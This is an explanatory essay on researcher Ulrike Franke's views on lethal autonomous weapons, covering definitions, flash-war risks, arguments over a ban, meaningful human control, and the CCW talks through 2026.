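# Ulrike Franke on autonomous weapons and their regulation

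## Who Ulrike Franke is and what she means by autonomous weapons

Ulrike Franke is a Paris-based researcher on European defence policy and military technology. Since the 2010s she has written about drones, military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), and lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These weapons, which campaigners call killer robots, can select and attack a target with no person taking part. States have discussed them at the United Nations since 2013. Some want a treaty banning them, some want rules on their use, and a few large military powers, including the United States and Russia, have resisted new binding law. When Franke spoke about this most directly, in 2018 and 2019, she sympathised with the campaigners but doubted that a general ban could work. Much of that position follows from how she defines an autonomous weapon.

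### From drones to AI

Franke studied at Sciences Po in Paris and at the University of St Gallen before her doctorate at New College, Oxford. Early in her career she worked part-time for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. She then joined the team researching the use of drones against terrorists for Ben Emmerson, the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, according to Panthéon-Sorbonne's profile *Ulrike Franke*.

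In her doctoral thesis, *The unmanned revolution*, Franke (2018) asked whether drones had changed war as deeply as their reputation suggested. She compared how the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom had brought drones into their armed forces, and looked for changes in operations, doctrine, strategy, organisation and society. The deepest change she found was social, in how combatants experience war. Most important for her later work, she found that the German debate about drones as a revolutionary technology was so intense that it held back both the purchase of drones and military thinking about how to use them. She made a similar complaint about AI in December 2019, in ECFR's *Not smart enough*, where she argued that the quarrel over killer robots had drawn public attention away from every other military use of AI. Lofthouse (2025), in *WAR OF THE DRONES*, reported on a lecture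 at All Souls College, Oxford, in which Franke returned to the question of her thesis.

Franke did most of her writing on autonomous weapons while at the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank with offices in several European capitals. She was a policy fellow in its London office in 2018 and later a senior policy fellow in Paris, and for a time she led its work on technology and European power. In the summer of 2019 she also held a fellowship in AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where she did part of the research for *Not smart enough* with funding from the London office of Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation.

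Her main post changed in 2026. The page for ECFR's *Live from MSC 2026*, a podcast recorded at that year's Munich Security Conference, still listed her as a senior policy fellow. By late 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, listed her on its page *Dr Ulrike Franke* as a senior associate fellow both there and at ECFR. She also teaches at Sciences Po, remains a policy affiliate of GovAI and co-hosts *Sicherheitshalber*, a German-language podcast on security and defence.

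### The definition and the weapons that partly fit it

Franke gave her plainest definition in November 2018, in ECFR's *Flash Wars*, a short article she timed to a meeting of states in Geneva. She wrote that LAWS are weapons that can carry out a full targeting cycle without human intervention. A targeting cycle runs from finding and identifying a target to attacking it. She added that these systems carry sensors and in most cases rely on AI to make decisions quickly.

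In March 2019 she repeated the definition almost word for word to the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2019), in *We are facing an increasing danger of a potential arms race*, but added that experts were still debating the exact definition and that LAWS "might" rely on AI. In her ECFR paper that December, she narrowed the test to the "critical functions" of the cycle, including selecting and engaging targets.

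This small difference in wording could decide real cases. Suppose a commander chooses the area, the hour and the type of target, and the weapon then picks out a particular vehicle and destroys it. On the 2018 wording, one could argue that the weapon has not carried out the *full* cycle, because a person did some of the work, but on the later wording it is plainly an autonomous weapon. The later wording is also closer to common usage. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross both build their definitions on selecting and engaging targets, and Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy used nearly the same wording in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* in November 2026.

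Governments have reasons to prefer other definitions. The British one, as Franke described it in 2019, covered only systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any conceivable weapon would meet that standard, so Britain could develop what most of the world calls LAWS and truthfully say that, by its own definition, it was not developing them. France rules out LAWS but permits "partially autonomous" weapons.

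Franke's examples are weapons already in service. The Patriot air-defence system detects, tracks and shoots down incoming missiles. Germany uses it alongside MANTIS, a short-range system against rockets and shells. Franke told the EURACTIV journalist Alexandra Brzozowski, in *Autonomous weapons, AI are future of defence but require ethical debate*, that nobody presses a button for each missile on either system, because a person would be too slow. Israel's Harpy, an attack drone, circles until it detects a radar's emissions, then dives into the radar and destroys it, also without a specific order.

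In her 2018 ECFR article, Franke wrote that such weapons "at least partly fit" her definition. She did not explain the "partly", but her descriptions suggest a reason. Patriot and MANTIS go through most of a targeting cycle alone, but they fire only at incoming projectiles, a class of target that people chose in advance. Harpy fits more closely because, although people decide to launch it, nobody confirms the particular radar it hits. Its main limit is that it can attack only targets that emit a radar signal. Harpy seems to fully meet the definition as Franke worded it in December 2019.

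She was not entirely consistent about where the threshold for autonomy lies. She told Liechtenstein that missile defence was "highly automated", that some drones then in development were a step above it, and that fully autonomous killer robots were not yet on the market. Nine months later she wrote that LAWS were rare and served only specific missions, which implies that some already existed. She probably treats autonomy as a matter of degree. This makes a ban hard to draft, because it would have to distinguish between weapons within arsenals that states already rely on, and it is one source of her doubts about a ban.

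### Intelligence is not autonomy

Franke distinguishes between "AI weapons" and "autonomous weapons", terms that people often use interchangeably. She explained to Brzozowski that intelligence is a system's ability to work out the best course of action towards its goals, while autonomy is its freedom to pursue them, so less supervision means more autonomy. She mostly uses "AI" to mean machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

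A system can have a high degree of either intelligence or autonomy without much of the other. Franke said that a highly intelligent system under tight restraint was entirely conceivable, though she did not name one. Project Maven, which she discusses elsewhere, is a good candidate in its original form. The Pentagon began it in 2017 with Google and other firms, and used machine learning to search drone footage for signs of hostile activity. The task is difficult, but the software did not need the freedom to act on what it found.

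An anti-personnel mine is the opposite case. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Gulf News that a mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. In Franke's terms, it has almost no intelligence but nearly complete freedom once a soldier has laid it. It is less clear whether a mine meets her definition of LAWS, because a pressure plate cannot identify what triggers it.

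In practice, AI and autonomy tend to increase together. Franke remarked that no one wants "a dumb system running around with a lot of freedom", and armed forces will be more willing to loosen supervision of a system that handles complicated surroundings well. AI makes autonomy more usable but is not required for it. A rule about AI in weapons would therefore leave out mines and cover a lot of software that never fires anything, while a rule about autonomy would do roughly the opposite.

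One weakness of the distinction is that it locates the danger in a system's freedom to act, when a system without that freedom can still shape a decision to kill. De Roucy-Rochegonde raised this concern about the software that now proposes targets to commanders, where an operator who approves every recommendation may only be supplying "a rubber stamp". Such software has little autonomy on Franke's scale, even if the operator contributes little to the decision.

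### Why armed forces want autonomy

Franke gave Brzozowski three military reasons for the interest in autonomous weapons, the first of which was speed. Computers can take in large amounts of information and respond within milliseconds, and warfare is getting faster. The argument from speed is strongest for air defence, where waiting for a human order could mean losing whatever the system protects. Franke wrote in 2019 that autonomy was particularly attractive for defensive systems. The argument is weaker for attacks on people or buildings, where there is often time for someone to check the target again.

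Stealth is a reason for autonomy that applies more to attack. Most drones of the time were remote-controlled or followed a pre-programmed path. A remote-controlled drone needs a radio link to its pilot, and an enemy can fairly easily detect the link and use it to find the drone. A system that needs no instructions in flight can operate without the link, which makes it harder to find. This advantage depends on cutting off the operator, so requiring that someone be able to call off the attack at any moment would remove much of it.

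A swarm is a group of many uncrewed systems that act individually but in coordination. No person could steer every drone in a swarm of hundreds, so the drones need decision-making software to sense their surroundings, exchange information and react to one another. Franke emphasised swarms in her 2019 ECFR paper. She argued that most military uses of AI make existing work faster or cheaper, whereas a swarm could do things that armed forces could not yet do at all. It could attack in successive waves until it broke through a defence, or hang over an area like a flying minefield. She cited the political scientist Paul Scharre, who expected swarms to make sheer mass decisive on the battlefield again, because a swarm can scatter and regroup, leaving the enemy no formation to surround. This was a forecast, and in 2019 Franke could point only to military trials and strong interest from armed forces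 and arms companies.

According to the same paper, another motive is that autonomous systems could reduce the number of people an army needs, along with costs, fatigue and human error. The paper also notes that armed forces can grant autonomy selectively, for instance by letting a vehicle navigate for itself while people keep control of targeting. The case for autonomy in general is therefore broader and easier to accept than the case for autonomous weapons.

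### The Geneva treaty and "meaningful human control"

The main forum for rules on these weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose member states meet in Geneva. As a framework convention, it supplies the general structure, while five protocols deal with particular kinds of weapon. Rules on LAWS could become a sixth protocol. The member states have handed the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which government delegations negotiate texts.

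The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text, and a majority that wants strong rules has to keep softening its draft until the last objector gives way. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, describes this happening at the review conference of November 2026, where most states backed talks on a binding protocol but Russia's refusal was enough to strike the word "negotiate" from the final report. Franke anticipated this difficulty in 2018, when she wrote that the outcome would depend mostly on how far states were willing to limit their own options, and judged that willingness to be limited.

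Much of the discussion in Geneva is about "meaningful human control", the idea that people should keep real and informed control over the use of force, whatever the weapon. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Daniele Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British organisation Article 36 with making the phrase central to the debate through a series of papers, including one from April 2013 on British policy towards fully autonomous weapons. The group is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful.

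The phrase caught on with governments partly because it is vague. It also lets them ask what the human must do without settling where automation ends and autonomy begins, which is a problem for every definition of LAWS, including Franke's. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that the person must be able to stop a malfunction before it harms civilians, be someone a court can hold responsible, and make the life-and-death decision. But they conceded in 2019 that states agreed on little beyond the phrase itself, hence the "empty box" of their title. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, Marxsen (2026) still found that its outlines needed to be more precise.

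To give the phrase some content, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most to least human control:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
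5. Software selects and attacks within a mission that people set at the start, with no further human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose the top two levels as the normal rule, with exceptions that states would have to agree on. One exception covers purely defensive systems such as MANTIS, for which supervision and a veto may be enough. A weapon can therefore partly fit Franke's definition of LAWS and still count as under meaningful human control. Harpy, as Franke describes it, belongs at the bottom of the scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering as a strong reason to have a person choose the target, because the situation on the ground may change between the launch and the strike, but Harpy is designed to choose the target itself.

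## What she fears from autonomous weapons and why she doubts a general ban

Harpy operates alone and searches for one kind of target. In 2018 and 2019, Franke worried mostly about what could happen once several armies had weapons like it and those weapons began reacting to one another. She also worried about machine error, about militias and terrorists getting the technology, and about whether a machine should decide to kill anyone at all.

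### Flash wars and the arms race

The idea of a "flash war" comes from flash crashes in finance, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before anyone understands why. In her 2018 ECFR article, Franke argued that autonomous weapons could set off the same kind of chain reaction. For example, a drone patrol might swerve near a border, and an air-defence system on the other side might classify the swerve as an attack and fire. If the remaining drones then struck the battery that launched the missile, the two countries would be exchanging fire before an officer on either side had looked at a screen. Franke told Liechtenstein that misread signals could start such an escalation and that it might take only a few seconds. She expected the problem to be worse in cyberspace, where nothing physical slows an attack down.

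There is some evidence for this, most of it indirect. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, points to a wargame at the RAND Corporation in which players set their simulated forces to "full auto" to show resolve. In one case the systems responded to an unexpected situation with force that no player had intended. Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, also recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged, partly on a gut feeling, that a satellite's warning of American missiles was false. In a fully automated system, nobody would have been there to doubt the warning. One wargame is weak evidence, and the analogy with finance is inexact because missiles and drones, unlike trades, take time to arrive. But regulators can restrain trading programs to some extent, and no binding international rules do the same on the battlefield.

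Speed also drives the arms race that Franke feared. If one state's weapons respond in milliseconds, a rival that waits for human approval may lose the exchange, so it automates too, even if it would rather not. Franke told the German broadcaster DW in June 2021 that some actors might have to adopt a degree of autonomy, "at least defensively", because people could not respond fast enough to autonomous attacks. Each round would leave less time for human judgement and so make a flash war more likely.

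### Error, attribution and non-state groups

Franke fears that autonomous weapons will make mistakes, first because of their training data. People produce, select and label the examples a system learns from, so it picks up their biases, often without anyone noticing. As a civilian example, she told Brzozowski that the American Civil Liberties Union had tested facial-recognition software on members of Congress, and that it mistook up to 28 of them for criminals, disproportionately people of colour. Sauer adds that engineers cannot fix an individual fault in a machine-learning system the way they can in ordinary software. The problem is worse in war, where training data is scarce and the enemy tries to deceive the system.

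Franke thought people trust computers too much because a calculator is always right. She wanted them to treat an AI system more like a human expert, whose advice they generally accept but still question. That is sensible for software that advises a commander, but it doesn't help with a weapon that finishes its attack before anyone can question it. Her reasoning therefore implies that LAWS require more caution than most other military AI.

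Autonomous weapons could also make it harder to establish who carried out an attack. Franke noted in 2018 that attacks of uncertain origin were already increasing, and that without a pilot, investigators have one less clue to the attacker's nationality or ideology. This would suit governments that want to deny an attack, as well as non-state groups. These groups are small, have little bureaucracy and adopt new technology quickly. Some had already used drones for propaganda and armed attacks, and Franke thought they might use facial recognition in attacks next. She considered them unlikely to acquire military-grade lethal autonomous weapons systems, but much of the underlying technology also has civilian uses, and the relevant code was already online.

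Franke agreed with Brzozowski that a ban would not bind terrorists, but added that it could stop states from developing the most sophisticated platforms, which terrorists then could not acquire. This is one of the few arguments for a ban that she made herself.

In the same interview she said that AI in surveillance scared her more than LAWS did in the short term, because surveillance systems were already in use and making mistakes every day.

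### Decisions over life and death

Franke told Liechtenstein that the ethical questions were "maybe most important". In 2018 she wrote that new weapons had for centuries put more distance between people and the act of killing, but a person still made the decision. She argued that LAWS would for the first time remove people from that decision completely. She quoted Sauer's warning that a society that no longer carries the burden of killing on its conscience risks abandoning a fundamental humanitarian principle.

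In a 2021 article, Sauer develops this into an argument from human dignity. A machine has no conception of what a death means, so letting an algorithm decide to kill someone reduces that person to a data point. The objection applies to soldiers as much as to civilians, so better target recognition would not answer it. Critics reply that nobody agrees on what dignity is. Sauer answers that the laws of war already depend on open-ended terms such as proportionality. He also cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not use the passengers as mere instruments, even to save people on the ground.

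Franke also described possible benefits. Machines can process more information than people, so they might make fewer mistakes and kill fewer civilians. They would not commit war crimes out of hatred or make mistakes in the heat of battle. Some developers hoped to program the laws of war into them, though she noted that this optimism had faded.

Even if these benefits materialise, they will not settle the ethical question, because a weapon that spares more civilians could still violate the dignity of every soldier it kills. Franke did not say which consideration should prevail. She attributed the case against machine killing to "ethicists" and told Brzozowski that the public as well as parliaments had to decide. Her verdict on a ban is therefore based mostly on what is practicable and little on the concern she ranked highest.

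### Her case against a general ban

She gave that verdict in the undated interview with Brzozowski, which probably took place in early September 2018. It refers to a European Parliament resolution from July and to talks in Geneva "last week", but not to the Parliament's resolution on autonomous weapons, which the EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies, dates to 12 September 2018.

Franke said she had a lot of sympathy for people calling for a ban, but thought banning all types of autonomous weapons would be "incredibly difficult, if not impossible". Some autonomous systems were already in use, and armed forces had strong reasons to want more. She was not sure that states should ban everything with some autonomy and AI, and thought it extremely difficult to draw a line. She also feared that any ban states agreed on would cover "something very specific", and that people would celebrate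 it, look away and miss the loopholes. She preferred norms and rules on how armed forces use the technology, though she did not say what they should contain.

She did not rule out prohibition altogether. In March 2019 she told Liechtenstein that states first had to agree on what they wanted to avoid, and then decide whether to limit the spread of certain systems, adopt common rules for their use or prohibit them.

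Her weakest objection is the one about existing systems. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, note that the 1995 ban on blinding lasers was unusual because it came before the weapons reached the battlefield. Other weapons norms, such as the one against anti-personnel mines, dealt with arms already in use. But Patriot and MANTIS do show that there are autonomous weapons few people would want to abolish.

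Later cases are less benign. Minor (2023), in *Laws for LAWS*, cites a UN panel's report on the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, an attack drone that can recognise targets automatically. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian forces tested drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight once switched to "Terminator mode". If such weapons become common, states will find them harder to give up, but the case for a treaty will also be stronger than when the standard example was a missile interceptor.

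### Where a ban would draw the line

Two possible bans show the difficulty. A broad ban would prohibit any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, while a narrow one would prohibit only weapons that select and attack *people*, and only if nobody can call off the attack. In the table's hypothetical swarm, a hundred drones search an area for armoured vehicles and divide the targets among themselves, and one operator can recall them all.

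| Weapon | Broad ban | Narrow ban |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot and MANTIS firing automatically | Prohibits them, although they protect people from missiles and shells | Allows them, because they aim at projectiles |
| Harpy | Prohibits it | Allows it, because it aims at radars, although a radar may have a crew |
| Swarm | Prohibits it | Allows it, because it aims at vehicles and an operator can recall it |

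No government that expects missile attacks will accept the broad ban, and even that ban leaves out software that proposes targets to a person who approves them without much thought. The narrow ban is far easier to sign because it prohibits almost nothing that armed forces are known to rely on. Under it, the people inside the armoured vehicles would still die, and an operator watching a hundred drones might have only seconds to notice a mistake. Franke feared that governments would congratulate themselves on such a treaty and go on building swarms.

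Keeping the broad ban but exempting air defence would be difficult too. Some states tried to keep air defence out of the Geneva debate by calling it "automatic" instead of "autonomous", arguing that it repeats a few pre-programmed actions in a controlled setting. Sauer replies that engineers recognise no clear boundary between the two.

Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether a ban covered a particular weapon. Franke's 2018 article mentions Taranis and nEUROn, two experimental European combat drones that could detect targets autonomously. Their makers had no official plans to let them attack without human intervention, but she wrote that this would be technically easy. Someone examining the aircraft from outside could not tell whether the makers had made that change.

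### A duty to keep control instead of a ban on a weapon

Sauer accepts much of this, although he belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He concludes that states should stop trying to define LAWS as a class. Any weapon can in principle acquire autonomous functions, so he wants the law to set out what people must do in the targeting cycle. States would take on a binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, with requirements that depend on the circumstances.

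He compares a frigate's defensive gun with a tank's AI-assisted gun in a city. The frigate's gun may select and fire at incoming anti-ship missiles by itself, if the crew switches it to that mode only briefly and on the open sea. People have then kept control through how they design and use the system. The tank's gun needs a person with a good understanding of the situation to fire every shell. Both guns can perform the same functions, but their targets and surroundings differ.

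The campaigners' own proposal had moved in this direction by 2020. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) sets out a treaty that would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data, but would prohibit only some of them. It has three parts:

- a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force
- a prohibition on weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and on weapons that select people as targets from data such as weight, heat or sound
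- specific obligations to keep all the other weapons under human control.

The general obligation addresses Franke's worry about loopholes. Because it governs conduct, it would still apply to a weapon that the drafters had not foreseen. Human Rights Watch also argues that treaties have drawn comparable lines before. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that a victim sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote control, so it distinguishes between similar devices by who controls them. On civilian research, the organisation notes that surgeons still use lasers despite the ban on blinding laser weapons. Franke had herself told Brzozowski that a military ban could coexist with civilian research, though she thought it very hard to stop people from using that research for military purposes.

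The blinding-laser precedent is weaker evidence that states will agree. Sauer describes those lasers as an exotic niche that armies could give up without feeling they had lost much, and says that armies could at least partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other weapons. Armies, however, see autonomy as useful almost everywhere.

Combining prohibitions with rules is now usually called the two-tier approach. Minor found broad support for it among states by early 2023. France, Germany and other European countries proposed to prohibit systems that cannot comply with the laws of war and to regulate the rest, and China also suggested prohibiting some systems and regulating others. The United States and its partners listed similar restrictions as good practice, including limits on target types and on an operation's duration, area and scale. Keaten reported in *UN and Red Cross step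 up call for international rules* that the two organisations had renewed their appeal for bans and restrictions, again without asking for a blanket ban. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* urges states to move past a "ban or bust" mentality. Franke was making a similar argument in 2018.

Under this approach Patriot and MANTIS would stay in service, with limits on when and where they fire automatically. Harpy could probably stay too, if its users restricted how long and over what area it searched. Human Rights Watch would completely prohibit a swarm that hunts soldiers by their body heat, while the European proposal would prohibit it only if it could not comply with the laws of war.

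The two-tier approach therefore answers Franke's point about existing systems and her doubt that states should ban everything. It makes the line easier to draw, though still difficult. Human Rights Watch would prohibit, for example, complex learning systems with "unpredictable or inexplicable effects", and manufacturers will argue that their own systems are predictable enough. Governments could also still become complacent, adopting a general duty of control and interpreting it loosely.

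Her point about military incentives still holds, because the replies show what a workable treaty could contain but give the large military powers no reason to sign it. The November 2026 review conference gave them until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Why agreement is both urgent and fragile

Franke seems to contradict herself in her 2018 article. She wrote that the danger of an arms race made international coordination "crucial and necessary", but also that the risk would remain even if states agreed not to develop or use LAWS, because one actor's use of them would push the others to follow. If the pressure is that strong, it is unclear what an agreement would achieve.

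Whether an agreement can hold depends on why states follow their rivals in building autonomous weapons. If autonomy benefits a state whatever its rivals do, every signatory has a reason to cheat, and the agreement will probably fail. If a state would rather do without such weapons and builds them only out of fear, an agreement can hold as long as the state trusts its rivals to comply. Franke's "reluctant" states are in this second position, so for them the two halves of her argument are compatible.

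But that trust requires verification, and autonomy is unusually hard to verify. Past arms-control treaties relied on counting tanks and missiles, but if the report from Chasiv Yar is right, a permitted drone can differ from a prohibited one only in a software setting.

The two-tier approach relieves some of the pressure because it allows automated defence. A state that suspected a rival of cheating could lawfully speed up its interceptors and would not have to answer with autonomous attack weapons of its own. Franke told DW that states might be forced to adopt the kind of autonomy that faster interception involves. But fast automated defences on both sides could still react wrongly to each other and contribute to a flash war.

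The risk of flash wars may nevertheless be a better basis for agreement than the arms race, because a state can hope to win an arms race but gains nothing from a war it did not choose to start. Sauer also appeals to the self-interest of the great powers, and notes that Chinese strategists already have a term, "battlefield singularity", for combat too fast for people to follow. Rivals could agree, for instance, that a person must approve any strike across a border in peacetime. This would regulate use, as Franke preferred, and would not require a definition of LAWS. It would still slow each side down somewhat, and each would have to believe that the other was also waiting for a human decision.

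Minor proposes that willing states go ahead without the holdouts, since their standards could influence countries that do not join. Human Rights Watch expects the stigma of a ban to have the same effect. Such influence is more plausible for weapons that armies can replace. Under a treaty without the main military powers, members would have to accept slower weapons than their likely opponents have, and according to Franke, that disadvantage pushes reluctant states into the race.

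## Human control and the UN talks in Geneva

Any treaty that the main military powers join will probably have to come out of the UN talks in Geneva, where each of them can block it. Franke was already pessimistic about these talks in 2018. Her brief comments from that time include a forecast that can be checked against the events of 2026.

### A divided Europe in 2018

In her ECFR article of November 2018, Franke described a range of proposals, from national rules that keep people "in the loop" to an international ban. She thought public opinion would somewhat influence the outcome, but less than states' willingness to accept limits, which she judged to be small.

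EU members also disagreed, and the EU took part in the talks without a common position. At the session of September 2018, Austria led a group of countries that wanted a full ban, while France and Germany argued for a political compromise. The European Parliament had just called for an international ban. Meanwhile, companies from Sweden, Greece, Spain and Italy were working with France on nEUROn, an experimental combat drone.

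Franke wanted Europe to coordinate and to set an example of open communication. She also wanted a public debate, because she expected the most important changes to be in society. She proposed that European funding for defence research include money for social science and public information. This advice left open which rules Europe should propose.

She was a little more specific in March 2019, when Liechtenstein interviewed her on the sidelines of a German Foreign Office conference on arms control. She proposed starting with the choice between containment, rules for use and prohibition, which makes sense because each aim calls for a different treaty. Containing the spread would require export controls, rules for use would mostly bind commanders, and a prohibition could also bind the ministries and companies that develop weapons.

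### Human control as one option among several

Franke mentions meaningful human control only once in the ECFR article, as something that national rules might guarantee. She does not define it there or in her interviews with Liechtenstein and Brzozowski, though she may have done so elsewhere, perhaps on her podcast.

Franke's list has human control at the mild end and a ban at the other, but the two overlap. Brzozowski had quoted to her a European Parliament resolution from July 2018 that called for a ban on "weapon systems that lack human control over the use of force". The scope of such a ban depends on what counts as control. It would prohibit Patriot in its automatic mode if a person has to approve every shot, but almost nothing if a person only has to switch the system on. Franke replied with her objections to a general ban and did not address the condition about control.

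She comes closest to the subject when she advises questioning an AI system as one would a human expert. She was talking about society's attitude to computers in general, so her advice is not a standard for weapons. But it does help with the most disputed case today, in which software finds a target and a person approves it.

### What it takes to approve a target

In *Autonome Waffen*, written for the German investigative outlet CORRECTIV, Eckert (2026) reported that in recent American strikes on Iran and Israeli strikes on Gaza, people sometimes only gave the order to attack, while automated systems selected the target and carried out the attack.

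Suppose the software in such an operation proposes a building as a target, and an officer with full authority to refuse approves it. A government can say that a human made the decision and name the person a court should hold responsible. A critic will ask what the officer knew. An officer who sees only coordinates and a confidence score cannot tell that the software relied on old information, and one with fifty more proposals waiting has little time to find out.

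This case clearly meets only one of Amoroso and Tamburrini's three requirements, which is that a court can hold the officer responsible. The officer may be unable to stop a malfunction before it harms civilians, and makes the life-and-death decision only in a formal sense. The case belongs at the third level of the scale they adapted from Sharkey. They would normally require at least as much human control as the second level, where a person chooses among several suggestions.

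The number of options on the screen matters less than it seems, because five suggestions from the same faulty data are no safer than one. The officer's information, time and practical freedom to refuse probably matter more. The comparison with an expert leads to a similar conclusion, because an officer can't question an expert who gives no reasons and wants an answer in ten seconds.

### Germany separates control from interaction

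The German government has also asked whether people can control a weapon without approving its attacks. In 2020 it told parliament that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon. It now takes a wider view of human control.

The Defence Ministry put a new AI policy document into force on 9 April 2026 and kept it classified for four months. *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (Fersen 2026), an article in an advocacy newsletter, quotes the document's central statement that human control "is not to be equated with human interaction". Some uses of a weapon therefore need no human interaction. The ministry expects to need less human involvement in air combat or at sea than in a city.

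The ministry gave Eckert two examples. In one, a ship's defences engage incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves once a person has authorised them. This closely resembles Sauer's example of a frigate whose crew keeps control of an automatic gun. In the other, a weapon lays down suppressive fire on enemy positions, without further human interaction, to rescue isolated soldiers. This is harder to defend on the same grounds, because the targets are places with people in them and the surroundings may be much less predictable than the open sea. The ministry gave no general answer when asked which steps of an attack a person must always take.

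Germany and France do set conditions. According to Fersen, they consider human judgement sufficient if people:

- understand how the system works
- validate the rules for its use
- review whether the weapon is lawful
- set a precise frame for the mission, including its aim, target types, duration and area.

These conditions would rule out releasing a poorly understood weapon into an unlimited area, but even Harpy, at the bottom of Sharkey's scale, could satisfy all four. Fersen objects that whoever sets the frame decides about categories and no longer about the individual person the system finds and attacks.

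German experts disagree about the change. Sauer and his colleague Vanessa Vohs welcomed it in July 2026 and judged the document up to date. This fits Sauer's long-held view that how much control is necessary depends on the circumstances. Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, a group critical of the armed forces, replied that the document contains no clear limits. His objection has some force, because the ministry refused to name a single step that always needs a person.

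Germany wants to outlaw a much smaller group of weapons. In a footnote that Fersen quotes, the ministry defines a LAWS as a system whose primary purpose is to use lethal force against people alone, and which perceives, assesses, decides, acts, evaluates and learns without any human influence. Fersen asks which existing or planned device meets all of these conditions. The British definition that Franke described in 2019 had a similar problem. Germany can support a binding prohibition on LAWS in this sense and still buy AI-supported loitering munitions, which the government regards as necessary for credible deterrence.

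### The text of September 2026

In Geneva, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years on a draft that could become the basis of an agreement. The December 2025 version of its *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to Franke's 2018 wording. Delegations had agreed to this wording only provisionally, reserving the right to reopen any part of the text until they had settled the whole.

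The UN talks in Geneva used a newer formula for the human role, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes a debate over its meaning at the September 2025 session. The word "meaningful" in the older phrase "meaningful human control" at least suggests a minimum, whereas "context-appropriate" allows the requirement to rise or fall with the situation. That flexibility is useful for a ship under missile attack, but a government can also use it to justify very little control.

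The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, in a UN transcript. The report sets out elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so it is not binding. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the agreement an important step, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

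Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that changes in the last hours of the talks had considerably diluted three years of work, weakening both the definition of an autonomous weapon and the safeguards for civilians. Fersen, who reports her comments, adds that the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording into the night, and that the United States mainly wanted flexibility in how people exercise their judgement.

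Van Rooijen campaigns for a treaty and has a reason to stress the losses, but the chair's account supports part of the complaint. In another UN transcript, the chair explains that he removed a much-disputed paragraph from the draft because neither "shall" nor "should" was workable. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" could make existing legal duties sound optional.

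States also interpreted the remaining wording in their own ways. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also rejected the text as a basis for a binding treaty. Eckert reports that Germany, which has favoured a binding protocol since 2024, also argued in Geneva that permanent direct control was unnecessary. Governments can therefore agree on what control requires but disagree on whether to make it law, and a treaty would not necessarily require more of them than the September text does.

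### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference in November had to decide what to do with this text. Seven countries, including Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Brazil, had proposed negotiations on a rulebook, ABC News reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, a coalition of 50 states led by Ireland wanted three negotiating sessions in 2027, 25 days in all, and a draft protocol by the end of that year's annual meeting. The summary names France, Germany and Italy among the coalition's members.

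Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Løvold then traced how the proposed mandate changed over the week:

| Time | Wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Contested wording in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
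| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Each change weakened the commitment. A protocol to the CCW is a treaty, while an "instrument" may be a declaration with no legal force. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the result as a two-year period for suggesting rules that could be binding or optional. The words "by consensus" mean any member can block the text again in 2028.

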